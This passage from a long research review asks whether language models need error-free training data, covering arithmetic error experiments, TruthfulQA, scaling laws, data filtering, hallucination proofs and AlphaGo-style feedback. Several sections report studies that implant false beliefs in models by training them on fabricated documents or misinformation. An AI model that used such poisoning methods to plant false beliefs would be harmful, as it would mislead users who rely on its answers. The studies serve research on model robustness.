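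The smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the smallest model still gave a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen. Its low score therefore partly reflects poor arithmetic, and the smaller models' low scores do not mean that they preferred mistakes. On a second set of problems, each shown with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference for the truth emerged at 12 million parameters and was again about 59 per cent at 86 million.

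The last column of the table shows why Krestnikov rejected the usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to the right answer and 5 per cent to each wrong one. The model is as likely to be wrong as right, but the right answer is still ten times as likely as any particular wrong answer. At 86 million parameters, the comparison with one wrong solution put the models 27.6 points above the neutral value, three times the 9 points Krestnikov found when counting all the wrong solutions.

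Krestnikov also had the models write solutions, always choosing the most probable continuation. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of the test problems, compared with 35.5 per cent for those trained with the false rule. Splitting may also account for some of this gap, since it can leave the right answer as the most probable one without raising its share.

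Random errors also did limited damage when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution received 36 per cent of the probability, well above the neutral value of 20 per cent. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models favoured whichever was more frequent, the rule or the truth. In the smallest models, a false rule that supplied 60 per cent of the solutions beat the correct solution in 72 per cent of comparisons, and one that supplied 80 per cent did so in 90 per cent.

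### What predictability explains

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov explained these results by compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. Random errors take up a lot of space when compressed because each needs its own entry, whereas a single false rule takes up about as little space as a true one. If this explanation were right, the model should assign more probability to the truth as the system of errors gets more complicated.

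The main evidence came from models trained with several false rules, with the program picking one at random for each problem. Adding a second rule raised the correct solution's win rate in comparisons from 47 to 79 per cent. But its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, so the apparent gain came from splitting the wrong answers between two forms. In a second test, a false multiplication rule used a table of between 1 and 64 stored numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct share did not rise as the table grew. Krestnikov therefore withdrew compression as an explanation.

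The second test also produced an exception that Krestnikov cannot explain. With only one stored number, the multiplication rule was as consistent as the other false rules, yet the correct answer scored 55.6 per cent against it.

A further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, varied how easily a model could predict the error. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus some amount. In one version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount, so a number ending in 3 might always lead to an answer 7 too high. In others, the amount depended on more digits or was random.

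| How the training data chose the wrong answer | Correct share across model sizes |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, by a rule no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| From three digits | 47.6–48.8% |
| From two digits | 48.6–49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one false rule for each type of problem | 49.3–50.7% |

Errors that followed a pattern the models could learn lowered the correct share from about 5 points above the neutral value to 7 below it. When the models could not learn the rule behind the errors, the effect was much the same as that of random errors, which fits the definition of systematic error as error that the learner can predict.

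The drop below 50 per cent is harder to interpret. In the one-digit version, the correct answer still held about 65 per cent when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected. It fell below half only when the other possible wrong answers were included. The models may have become less sure of the arithmetic rather than more inclined towards the false answers, but the saved results are not enough to tell which happened. The safer conclusion is that a consistent error can compete with the truth on equal terms, so models tend to favour whichever is more common.

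### Popular misconceptions

Models trained on web text have far more information to learn from than Krestnikov's did. The best-known test of whether they repeat popular mistakes is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are probable in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

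The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions. The human benchmark, a graduate student who answered 250 of the questions and could look things up online, scored 94 per cent. Larger models usually did worse. A GPT-J model with 6 billion parameters was 17 per cent less truthful than a related one with 125 million. On similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, larger models did better, which suggests that they had learned the misconceptions better.

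These scores do not measure how often GPT-3 was wrong in general, because for about half of the questions, Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded most of those it answered correctly. On the other hand, an answer such as "no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21 per cent of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the student's.

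Later models did much better. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, asked models to choose between one true and one false answer, and judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Larger models also no longer did worse than smaller ones, apparently even without post-training. *ConflictScore*, a 2026 paper on conflicting evidence, reports a score of about 85 for gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, when it could revise its answers using retrieved documents. These figures come from different versions of the test, so they are only loosely comparable.

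One likely reason for the improvement is that popular misconceptions usually have well-known written corrections. A capable model can learn the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck and also learn that it is false. The questions have also been public since 2021, and Evans and colleagues note that developers may have targeted them in post-training.

Models can still share mistakes on less familiar subjects. *MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions about misconceptions in magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, but the other four models, from four different developers, all missed the same question. Ten questions are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the overlap is what one would expect if the four models had learned from the same mistaken sources.

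None of these tests can reveal a mistake that everyone makes, because people wrote the answer keys.

### Adding false documents to a trained model

Researchers can also study shared errors by training an already trained model further on false documents. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) did this with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 facts with a plausible falsehood, for example that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. They then continued pretraining the models on statements of these facts and falsehoods, in styles such as news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

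When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to more than 55 per cent when 90 or 100 per cent were. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 64 per cent, so being larger did not make a model more resistant. Roughly a quarter to a third of answers matched neither the true version nor the false one. So when true and false statements were equally common, the models still gave the true answer somewhat more often than the false one, perhaps because of what they had learned in their original pretraining.

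A model's preference often stayed stable for a long time and then switched abruptly. At first, the models could produce plausible explanations for their new answers, such as the claim that helium has four protons. The false statements also lowered scores on a test of common sense. However, the extra training text that Churina and colleagues used was unusually concentrated, since it consisted entirely of statements about the chosen facts.

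A model that gives a false answer may still use the true fact elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matched models on true statements. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time.

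The models were then used in a game in which a fixed program picked a country's capital from eight cities, using a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question was whether the capital was one of four named cities. False training raised the rate at which the program chose the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, but it lowered overall accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points because mixed-up answers often led the program to a third city. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 88 to 62 per cent.

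Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained models on text in which 100 passages, less than 2 per cent of the total, came from such posts. The models mentioned arson arrests 15 times in 36 answers about the fires, compared with once after training on neutral text and three times after training on corrected posts.

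Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in most answers, even when the passage gave the correct figure of 24. No answer made the false claim when the passage described the charges accurately.

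### Weighing sources by reliability

A common reply is that a model could learn that encyclopedias are more reliable than anonymous posts and give their claims more weight. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary training can produce something like this.

Researchers gave famous people code names and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to answer questions about them. The training data also contained statements of who each code name stood for, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new tagged statements, with no questions about them. When they tested it, it relied more on the new statements with the reliable tag.

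The effect was small, though it grew with model size, and it did not carry over fully to other kinds of question. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind a code name, it did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and they could not explain why.

Lin and colleagues had already found signs that a model can distinguish between different kinds of source. When the prompt encouraged accuracy, GPT-3 answered that the sweetener aspartame is not known to cause health problems. When the prompt contained examples in the style of a conspiracy theorist, GPT-3 listed cancer, diabetes and brain tumours.

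Evidence is mixed on whether models favour the more credible documents in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting statements about fictional people and organisations. Most models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent while keeping most of the original preferences.

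Knowing which sources to trust may also add little. When a model in *ConflictScore* judged the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before answering, its TruthfulQA score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. A November 2026 survey, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, still lists as an open question how a system should choose between conflicting sources.

Shared mistakes pose a deeper problem for learning reliability from text. In the experiment with code names, a source was reliable if it agreed with the rest of the data. If most of the data shares a mistake, the few sources that get the answer right will look unreliable on that question. They can still earn trust by being right about other things, but so can the sources that are wrong on this one. In 1975, for example, the medical textbooks that blamed ulcers on stress were among the most reliable sources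 on most other medical questions.

### Contradictions with other knowledge

A false claim can also conflict with what a model has learned elsewhere. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such conflicts protect a model. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on each of 24 false claims in turn, using 40,000 generated documents that supported the claim and the same amount of ordinary web text.

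Claims that contradicted basic science were fragile. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but flagged it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. More plausible claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, were usually robust. The model continued to defend them when told to reason from first principles, and even when another model pointed out contradictions over four rounds of debate.

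Slocum and colleagues separately tested Qwen3-32B, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, and found that false answers did not consistently decline as the reasoning grew to about 1,200 tokens. In one example, the reasoning included the common recommendation to bake cakes at 350°F, but the final answer was still 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training does little to reward models for questioning what they have firmly learned.

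Contradictions may have more influence if they appear in the training data itself. Krestnikov added steps to some problems to check one result against another, which made the false rule harder to apply consistently. The correct solution then won 71 per cent of comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47, and 60 per cent in the largest, up from 51. Krestnikov did not measure the correct share here, so these gains may be overstated.

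This protection disappears if the mistakes are consistent with one another. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, a program replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed list, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the originals. Real misconceptions are rarely this consistent, but a long-standing scientific error often comes with supporting explanations, as did the claims in the documents that Slocum and colleagues generated. For example, the theory that stress causes ulcers fitted well with what doctors knew about stomach acid.

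### Correction from outside

If nothing in the training text shows that a claim is mistaken, people or other sources can sometimes correct it later. TruthfulQA offers some evidence of this. Evans and colleagues found that models without post-training scored well below chat models of similar general ability, and concluded that post-training substantially improves truthfulness.

Human feedback works less well when raters share the misconception or reward answers that merely sound right. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives this kind of explanation for why two older chat models, Mixtral 8×22B and Gemma 2 27B, scored only about 51 per cent on TruthfulQA despite different training methods. This is plausible, but the scores alone do not establish it.

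Tian and Rizoiu tested correction more directly. Further training on text that did not mention the affected countries did not remove the false capitals, and in one set of runs false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. After training on the correct capitals, the models preferred the right capital on direct questions at least 96 per cent of the time.

But correction sometimes restored the answers without restoring the decisions. In one experiment where false statements had completely replaced the true ones, the game's accuracy after correction was 10.8 per cent, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. Models given the same correction without the earlier false training reached 88.4 per cent. The yes-or-no answers of the models with the false training had become nearly uninformative, and they rarely led the program to the old false capital.

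The damage was much smaller when the earlier training had included the true statements alongside the false ones, with accuracy after correction at 82.7 per cent. That mixture is closer to the web, where a correct account often exists somewhere. The severe result also comes from only three runs of one model, so it shows that correction can fail in this way, but not that it usually does.

### How accurate the data has to be

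A model can learn the right answer to a question from flawed data if the right answer outweighs each wrong one, or if something else exposes the mistakes, such as a source's poor record, a conflict with well-supported facts or an outside check. This requirement is much weaker than perfect data. A training set could meet it even if 40 per cent of the pages on every question were wrong. However, a single error could be enough to fail it if no other page dealt with that question and nothing could expose the mistake.

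The requirement is harder to meet for a model that is meant to surpass the best human experts. On questions those experts get wrong, the correct answer will rarely be the most common one in the text, so the model usually has to detect the mistake. The text may already contain some clues. Researchers had reported bacteria in human stomachs long before Warren and Marshall, and a model trained on the medical literature of 1975 could have drawn on those reports. But the reports did not establish whether the bacteria caused ulcers or merely lived in the same place. Settling the question took trials, which showed that antibiotics kept ulcers from coming back.

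## Errors in pretraining text and the scaling of language models

Most faults in web text are cruder than mistaken scientific claims. They include garbled characters, menus, spam and pages that repeat one phrase hundreds of times. Developers remove much of this before pretraining, but some always gets through. To find out whether what remains limits how good a model can become or only slows its learning, researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's next-token loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on.

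### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known formula is the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 language models in 2022:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from finished training runs. In the version that Subramanyam and colleagues quote, A is 406.4, a is 0.34, B is 410.7, b is 0.28 and E is 1.69. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.16 and the data term is 0.18, so the predicted loss is 2.03. Ten times as much text would cut the data term to 0.09 and leave the size term and E unchanged.

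E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no model can predict text perfectly. Where web pages disagreed about the capital of Australia, an ideal predictor had an average loss of 0.61, but its loss would be 0 if every page said Canberra. Errors in the text can therefore raise the irreducible loss, even when the model still ranks the right answer first.

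### Adding data quality to the formula

Subramanyam and colleagues extended the law with a measure of data quality, Q:

L = A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g) + E

Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse. In their experiments, Q was the share of documents they left intact. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text, after replacing half of the tokens with random ones in up to 50 per cent of the documents. They then measured the model's loss on clean text.

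| Training tokens | Loss, all documents clean | Loss, half the documents corrupted | Measured gap | Gap under the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The fitted constants are B = 1,441.5, b = 0.396, g = 0.401 and E = 3.44. With 1 billion clean tokens, the data term is 0.39. If half the documents are corrupted, Q^g is 0.76 and the data term rises to 0.52.

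D tokens of quality Q are worth D × Q^(g/b) clean tokens, because D^b × Q^g equals (D × Q^(g/b))^b. How much corruption reduces the value of the data therefore depends on g/b. Subramanyam and colleagues instead note that g is well below 1 and conclude that models tolerate moderate corruption better than classical theory suggests. That comparison is misleading because g already includes b. For the language model, g/b is 1.01, so a developer would need about twice as much text to reach the same loss if half of the documents were corrupted. This is what one would expect if the model learned almost nothing from the corrupted documents but was not otherwise harmed by them. In a second experiment, on translation from English to German, g/b was 0.69, so half-corrupted data was worth about 62 per cent as much as clean data.

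Q appears only in the data term, which shrinks towards zero as D grows for any Q above zero. The formula therefore implies that enough data can offset any amount of corruption short of Q = 0. Subramanyam and colleagues built this into the law without proving it, and their results leave some doubt. Between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, the gap should have shrunk by a factor of 2.5 but shrank by only about a third. Corruption may leave a lasting gap in a model of that size, or the fit may be poor at the largest amount of data.

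A larger model might have closed the gap, but the experiments used only one model size for each task. For the same reason, the fitted E of 3.44 includes the model-size term, so it is not an estimate of how unpredictable English is. The experiments also tested only random corruption, not falsehoods repeated across many pages.

### Random tokens and junk pages

Corrupting documents also leaves fewer good ones to learn from. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, avoided this by adding noise to a clean collection of about 8 billion tokens. They trained models with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters on mixtures with 1, 5 or 20 per cent random tokens. Loss on clean text was about 0.2 per cent higher with 5 per cent noise than with none, and about 1 per cent higher with 20 per cent. A model with 774 million parameters trained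 with 5 per cent noise ended with a loss of 2.83, compared with 2.82 without noise.

Ru and colleagues attribute this to the difference between gibberish and English. A few tokens are enough for the model to distinguish them, so what it learns about gibberish need not affect its predictions for English. There is also little to learn from gibberish, because random tokens have hardly any pattern. The model's loss on the gibberish fell very slowly during training.

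The effect on later tasks was less regular. Ru and colleagues tested the models on four text classification tasks, including judging whether film reviews were favourable, by training a simple classifier on top of each model's fixed weights. The model trained with 20 per cent random tokens averaged 71.3 per cent accuracy, and the model trained on clean text averaged 71.2. A third model was trained with 5 per cent noise drawn from one narrow part of the vocabulary. This noise was easier to predict, and the model had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with 5 per cent ordinary random tokens, but its average accuracy was only 69.8 per cent. The difference vanished when Ru and colleagues used a slightly more complex classifier.

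Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added far more junk. They started with 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models on them repeatedly until the loss levelled off or computing power ran out. The junk was either strings of invented words, such as "hqovl" and "wesqae", or additional web pages with their words in random order. At the extreme, shuffled pages outnumbered normal ones eight to one.

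Junk in the training data made a model with 15 million parameters worse. With 330 million parameters, the invented words did little harm, and most of the mixtures with shuffled pages eventually gave better results than the original collection. The only exception was the mixture with the most shuffled text, and its loss was still falling when the researchers stopped training. Shuffled pages can help because they keep related words together. A shuffled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris", which gives the model a hint that the two are connected.

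Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can process good and bad text with separate components, while a small one has to use the same components for both. They prove this for a very simple linear model in which the inputs for different tasks do not overlap.

A model can set junk aside only if it can recognize it. The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage at the first token of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the words are in order. A false sentence in a well-written article poses a similar problem, since the sentences before it may contain no sign of the error.

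### Filtering at different budgets

Large models can cope with a lot of junk, but developers still filter their data because filtering saves a great deal of computing power. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) compared several filters by training more than 500 models. The paper's own filter ranks web pages by how closely they resemble questions from ten standard tests and keeps the top tenth. Models trained on the selected pages needed about a fifth of the computing power to reach the same average test accuracy as models trained on unfiltered pages.

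The gain varied greatly between tests. On one version of the data, the saving was about tenfold for simple science questions but less than twofold for a test of what pronouns refer to. But on 39 other tests, models trained on these pages did worse than models trained on pages chosen by an older, more general filter. A page's quality in this sense depends on the task.

Mizrahi and colleagues compared keeping the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of pages, and found that the best share rose with the computing budget, measured in arithmetic operations. Keeping 3 per cent was best at 10²⁰ operations, 10 per cent at around 10²², and 30 per cent above 10²³. Their fitted curve gives the best percentage as 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is the number of operations, so the best percentage rises tenfold when C rises 10,000-fold. If the curve continued unchanged, it would reach 100 per cent at about 4 × 10²⁵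 operations. The researchers did not test budgets near that level and say that a different curve might fit better there.

Mohri and colleagues went further and asked whether the best filter might eventually be none. They applied five filters to their 670 million tokens.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
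| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass the three filters above and others like them | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that a quality classifier prefers, without duplicates | 2.1% |

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three cleaner collections of English text. The unfiltered pages gave the worst results with a small computing budget but the best with a large one, and every model with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on them than on any of the filtered sets. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which may have been too few for a fair comparison, so they enlarged that set to 100 million tokens. The unfiltered pages still gave better results.

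The unfiltered pages needed more passes to overtake RefinedWeb when there was more text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens, the unfiltered pages never overtook RefinedWeb. Larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes.

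Mohri and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how much computation a training run would need before using all 240 trillion tokens of a pre-2023 version of Common Crawl worked better than using filtered text. Two methods gave about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, though they cite a forecast of runs with 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so with four passes through the text, the estimate implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate also requires extrapolating from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many, and it compares the full archive only with RefinedWeb, not with more strictly filtered text.

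The 10³⁰ figure is far above the 4 × 10²⁵ that follows from Mizrahi and colleagues' curve, but the two refer to different data. The text that Mizrahi and colleagues call unfiltered had already been cleaned and deduplicated, and it included passages rewritten by a language model. They also assumed an unlimited supply of good pages, whereas Mohri and colleagues trained their model on the same good pages many times. Eventually, their model learned more from even poor pages than from repeating the good ones.

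Both studies are consistent with a simple account of why filtering helps. On a small training budget, every junk page takes the place of a better one. On a very large budget, the model has already read the good pages several times, and the remaining pages do little harm and add something. On this account, filtering saves money, but a model can keep improving without clean text. Random junk therefore gives premise 1 little support.

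### False text that looks like good text

Mohri and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to falsehoods. They expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital if it were trained on enough pages containing the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen". They argue that such pages are rare, based on a small check of Common Crawl. They searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and used a language model to judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting pages per question. The ratios were similar in biology and medical genetics, and they found no contradicting pages on world religions.

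This is reassuring for questions that appear in textbooks. But the check treated the accepted answer as correct, so it does not cover questions that experts get wrong, such as the cause of ulcers in 1975.

Filters are unlikely to remove such errors. Mohri and colleagues analyse a simple model in which a filter improves the answer to a question only if it keeps a larger share of the correct pages than of the wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 pages on some question are correct. A filter that keeps half of the correct pages and a quarter of the wrong ones leaves 40 correct and 5 wrong, which raises the correct share to 89 per cent. If it keeps half of each, the share stays at 80 per cent. Filtering by repeated lines or common English words offers no obvious way to separate true statements from equally well-written false ones.

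Quality classifiers have a similar weakness. Developers usually train one to distinguish a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that score highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) found that this usually improves a model's test results, and attributed the improvement to how the classifier scores pages. The score depends on how much more likely a page is to come from the trusted set than from the web, so a page can score well by being unlike typical web text, without closely resembling the trusted documents.

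In one experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select a fifth of a very large web collection as a new trusted set, big enough to train on without repetition. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1 per cent on test questions. A second classifier used the set as its reference to pick pages from the web collection, and a model trained on those pages scored 53.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages at scale, and that collecting a small "golden" set to train on is less useful because such sets lack variety. For the argument about perfect data, this means that training on the text developers trust most does not always produce the best model.

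### Why loss is a poor measure of truth or skill

Most of this evidence uses next-token loss, which is convenient because it changes smoothly as models grow. But it averages over every token, and only a few tokens affect whether a statement is true. Suppose that one token in a thousand does. If the probability a model gave the right word at each of these points fell from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, its average loss would rise by less than 0.005. Repeated runs with the same settings often differed by that much in the experiments by Subramanyam and colleagues, so a model could get every one of these facts wrong and its loss would barely change.

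A model's loss is also lower when its predictions match the test text, whether or not that text is right, as in the Canberra example. Similarly, a scaling law for a model trained on human chess games can show how quickly the model approaches the best possible prediction of those games, but not when it would start to play better than the champion.

Comparing data sets by loss is also difficult because, as Mizrahi and colleagues point out, easy text produces a low training loss regardless of its quality. A page that repeats one sentence, for example, is very easy to predict. They therefore compared their models by test accuracy.

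Even loss on trusted text can mislead. When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered the training data more strictly, test accuracy generally rose, but loss on the trusted documents often fell at first and then rose. For two of the trusted sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. Models trained on the filtered data predicted some trusted documents better and the rest worse. The documents they predicted better were the least like ordinary web text and the closest to the test questions.

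Mohri and colleagues checked their main result on three sets of test questions and found roughly the same trends, though with much more noise. This makes the benefit of unfiltered text less likely to be an artefact of measuring loss. But the questions were easy, chosen because small models could answer some of them, so the results could not show whether junk would hold back a model near or above the level of the best people.

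### Errors from error-free text

A model trained on perfect text would still make mistakes. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala prove that under some conditions a language model must invent facts even if its training text contains no factual errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what someone ate for lunch on a particular day. It applies to calibrated models, for which things given a 10 per cent probability happen about 10 per cent of the time. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration by rewarding them for matching the frequencies in their text.

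Suppose that a language model is trained on 1,000 true statements about people's lunches, and 200 of them describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in the text. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source would describe lunches that are not in the text. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 per cent of its probability to such lunches. The text does not show which of them took place, and possible lunches vastly outnumber real ones, so nearly all the model's statements about new lunches will be false. As a result, about a fifth of all its statements will be false, even though every statement in its training text was true.

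Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the analysis to errors in general. They show that the usual training objectives would lead a model to produce errors even if its training data had none, and they expect the errors and half-truths in real text to add to these errors. Their analysis does not depend on next-token prediction or on a particular type of network, and it also covers models that reason step by step or search for documents. To illustrate the problem, they asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

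Perfect data in the strict sense is therefore not enough to produce a model that makes no mistakes. The data in the lunch example lacks coverage, much like the textbooks in Lee's argument. Missing coverage matters less where facts follow a rule, as sums do. Developers can also train a model to say when it does not know, which makes it worse at predicting its original training text but more truthful.

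The proof does not show that language models are limited to human ability, since a person who had never read about a particular lunch could not say what it was either. It does mean that a false answer from a language model is weak evidence that its training text contained the same falsehood.

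## Exact feedback in place of perfect data

A language model trained on error-free text would still make mistakes. The Go programs that inspired the argument for perfect data learned mostly from poor moves, but they had the advantage of a rule that determines exactly who has won. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether the programs needed such exact feedback to become superhuman.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero learned

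AlphaGo first learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes training a network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. The network chose the human's move 57 per cent of the time. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game an algorithm made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The new network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80 per cent of games.

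The researchers also used self-play games to train a second kind of network, which estimated who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The human games contained plenty of mistakes, but those games were only a starting point for AlphaGo.

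AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, used no human games at all. It repeated the following cycle:

1. A network looks at the position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Its weights are random at first, so its suggestions and estimates are worthless.
2. The program tries out continuations, 1,600 for each move, and plays a move that this search favours.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the winner +1 and the loser −1.
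4. Training moves the network's suggestions towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the results.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

AlphaGo Zero's early games were close to random. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

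The rules scored whole games exactly, but they did not score individual moves. A player who makes a hundred good moves and then one fatal blunder gets −1 for every position in the game. If a player wins 60 per cent of games from some position against an equal opponent, the result will mark that favourable position as lost in the other 40 per cent. The average result is still 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, which correctly shows a small advantage. AlphaGo Zero's feedback on individual positions was therefore very noisy, but it worked because the noise averaged out, as it does with randomly mislabelled pictures. The search in step 2 was also fallible, since it relied on the network's own estimates, but it only had to choose better moves than the network would have chosen without it.

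Even the results were not always exact. To save computing power, AlphaGo Zero resigned games when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. The researchers let a tenth of the games continue to the end to check these estimates, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5 per cent of resignations gave up a game the program could have won. If premise 2 requires a source with no errors, it is false of AlphaGo Zero, which is supposed to be its best example. But the errors were few, and the program would presumably have done at least as well without them.

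Critics soon pointed out how unusual Go is. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that the approach would not work for "more ill-structured problems like natural-language understanding", which lack a clear objective. His objection is an early version of premise 3. It concerns how many tasks have a usable score and does not address how accurate the score has to be.

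### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Exact scoring did not make Go programs play perfectly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman program that learned mainly from self-play. Human amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

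It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the strengthened version, and the attacker won 91 per cent of the time.

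The rules would have scored such games correctly, but KataGo has this weakness because self-play rarely produces large rings, which left it almost no examples to learn from. KataGo still counts as superhuman, so neither a system nor its training data has to be perfect for the system to be superhuman.

### How a verifier trains a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) brings the same approach to language models. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. A model answers the same question several times, a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group:

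score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem and the verifier accepts three. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each accepted answer scores +1.29 and each rejected one −0.77. The update raises the probability of every token in the accepted answers and lowers it for every token in the rejected ones. Clipping limits how much a single update can change a probability.

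Nobody has to write out a correct solution. The model needs only its own attempts, most of which were wrong in this case, and something to compare their final answers with. But the model has to succeed sometimes. If the verifier rejects all eight answers, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The feedback is also crude, because an answer that is right by luck earns the same score as one reached by sound reasoning.

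The table shows what happens to the scores if the verifier makes mistakes about these eight answers, three of which are right.

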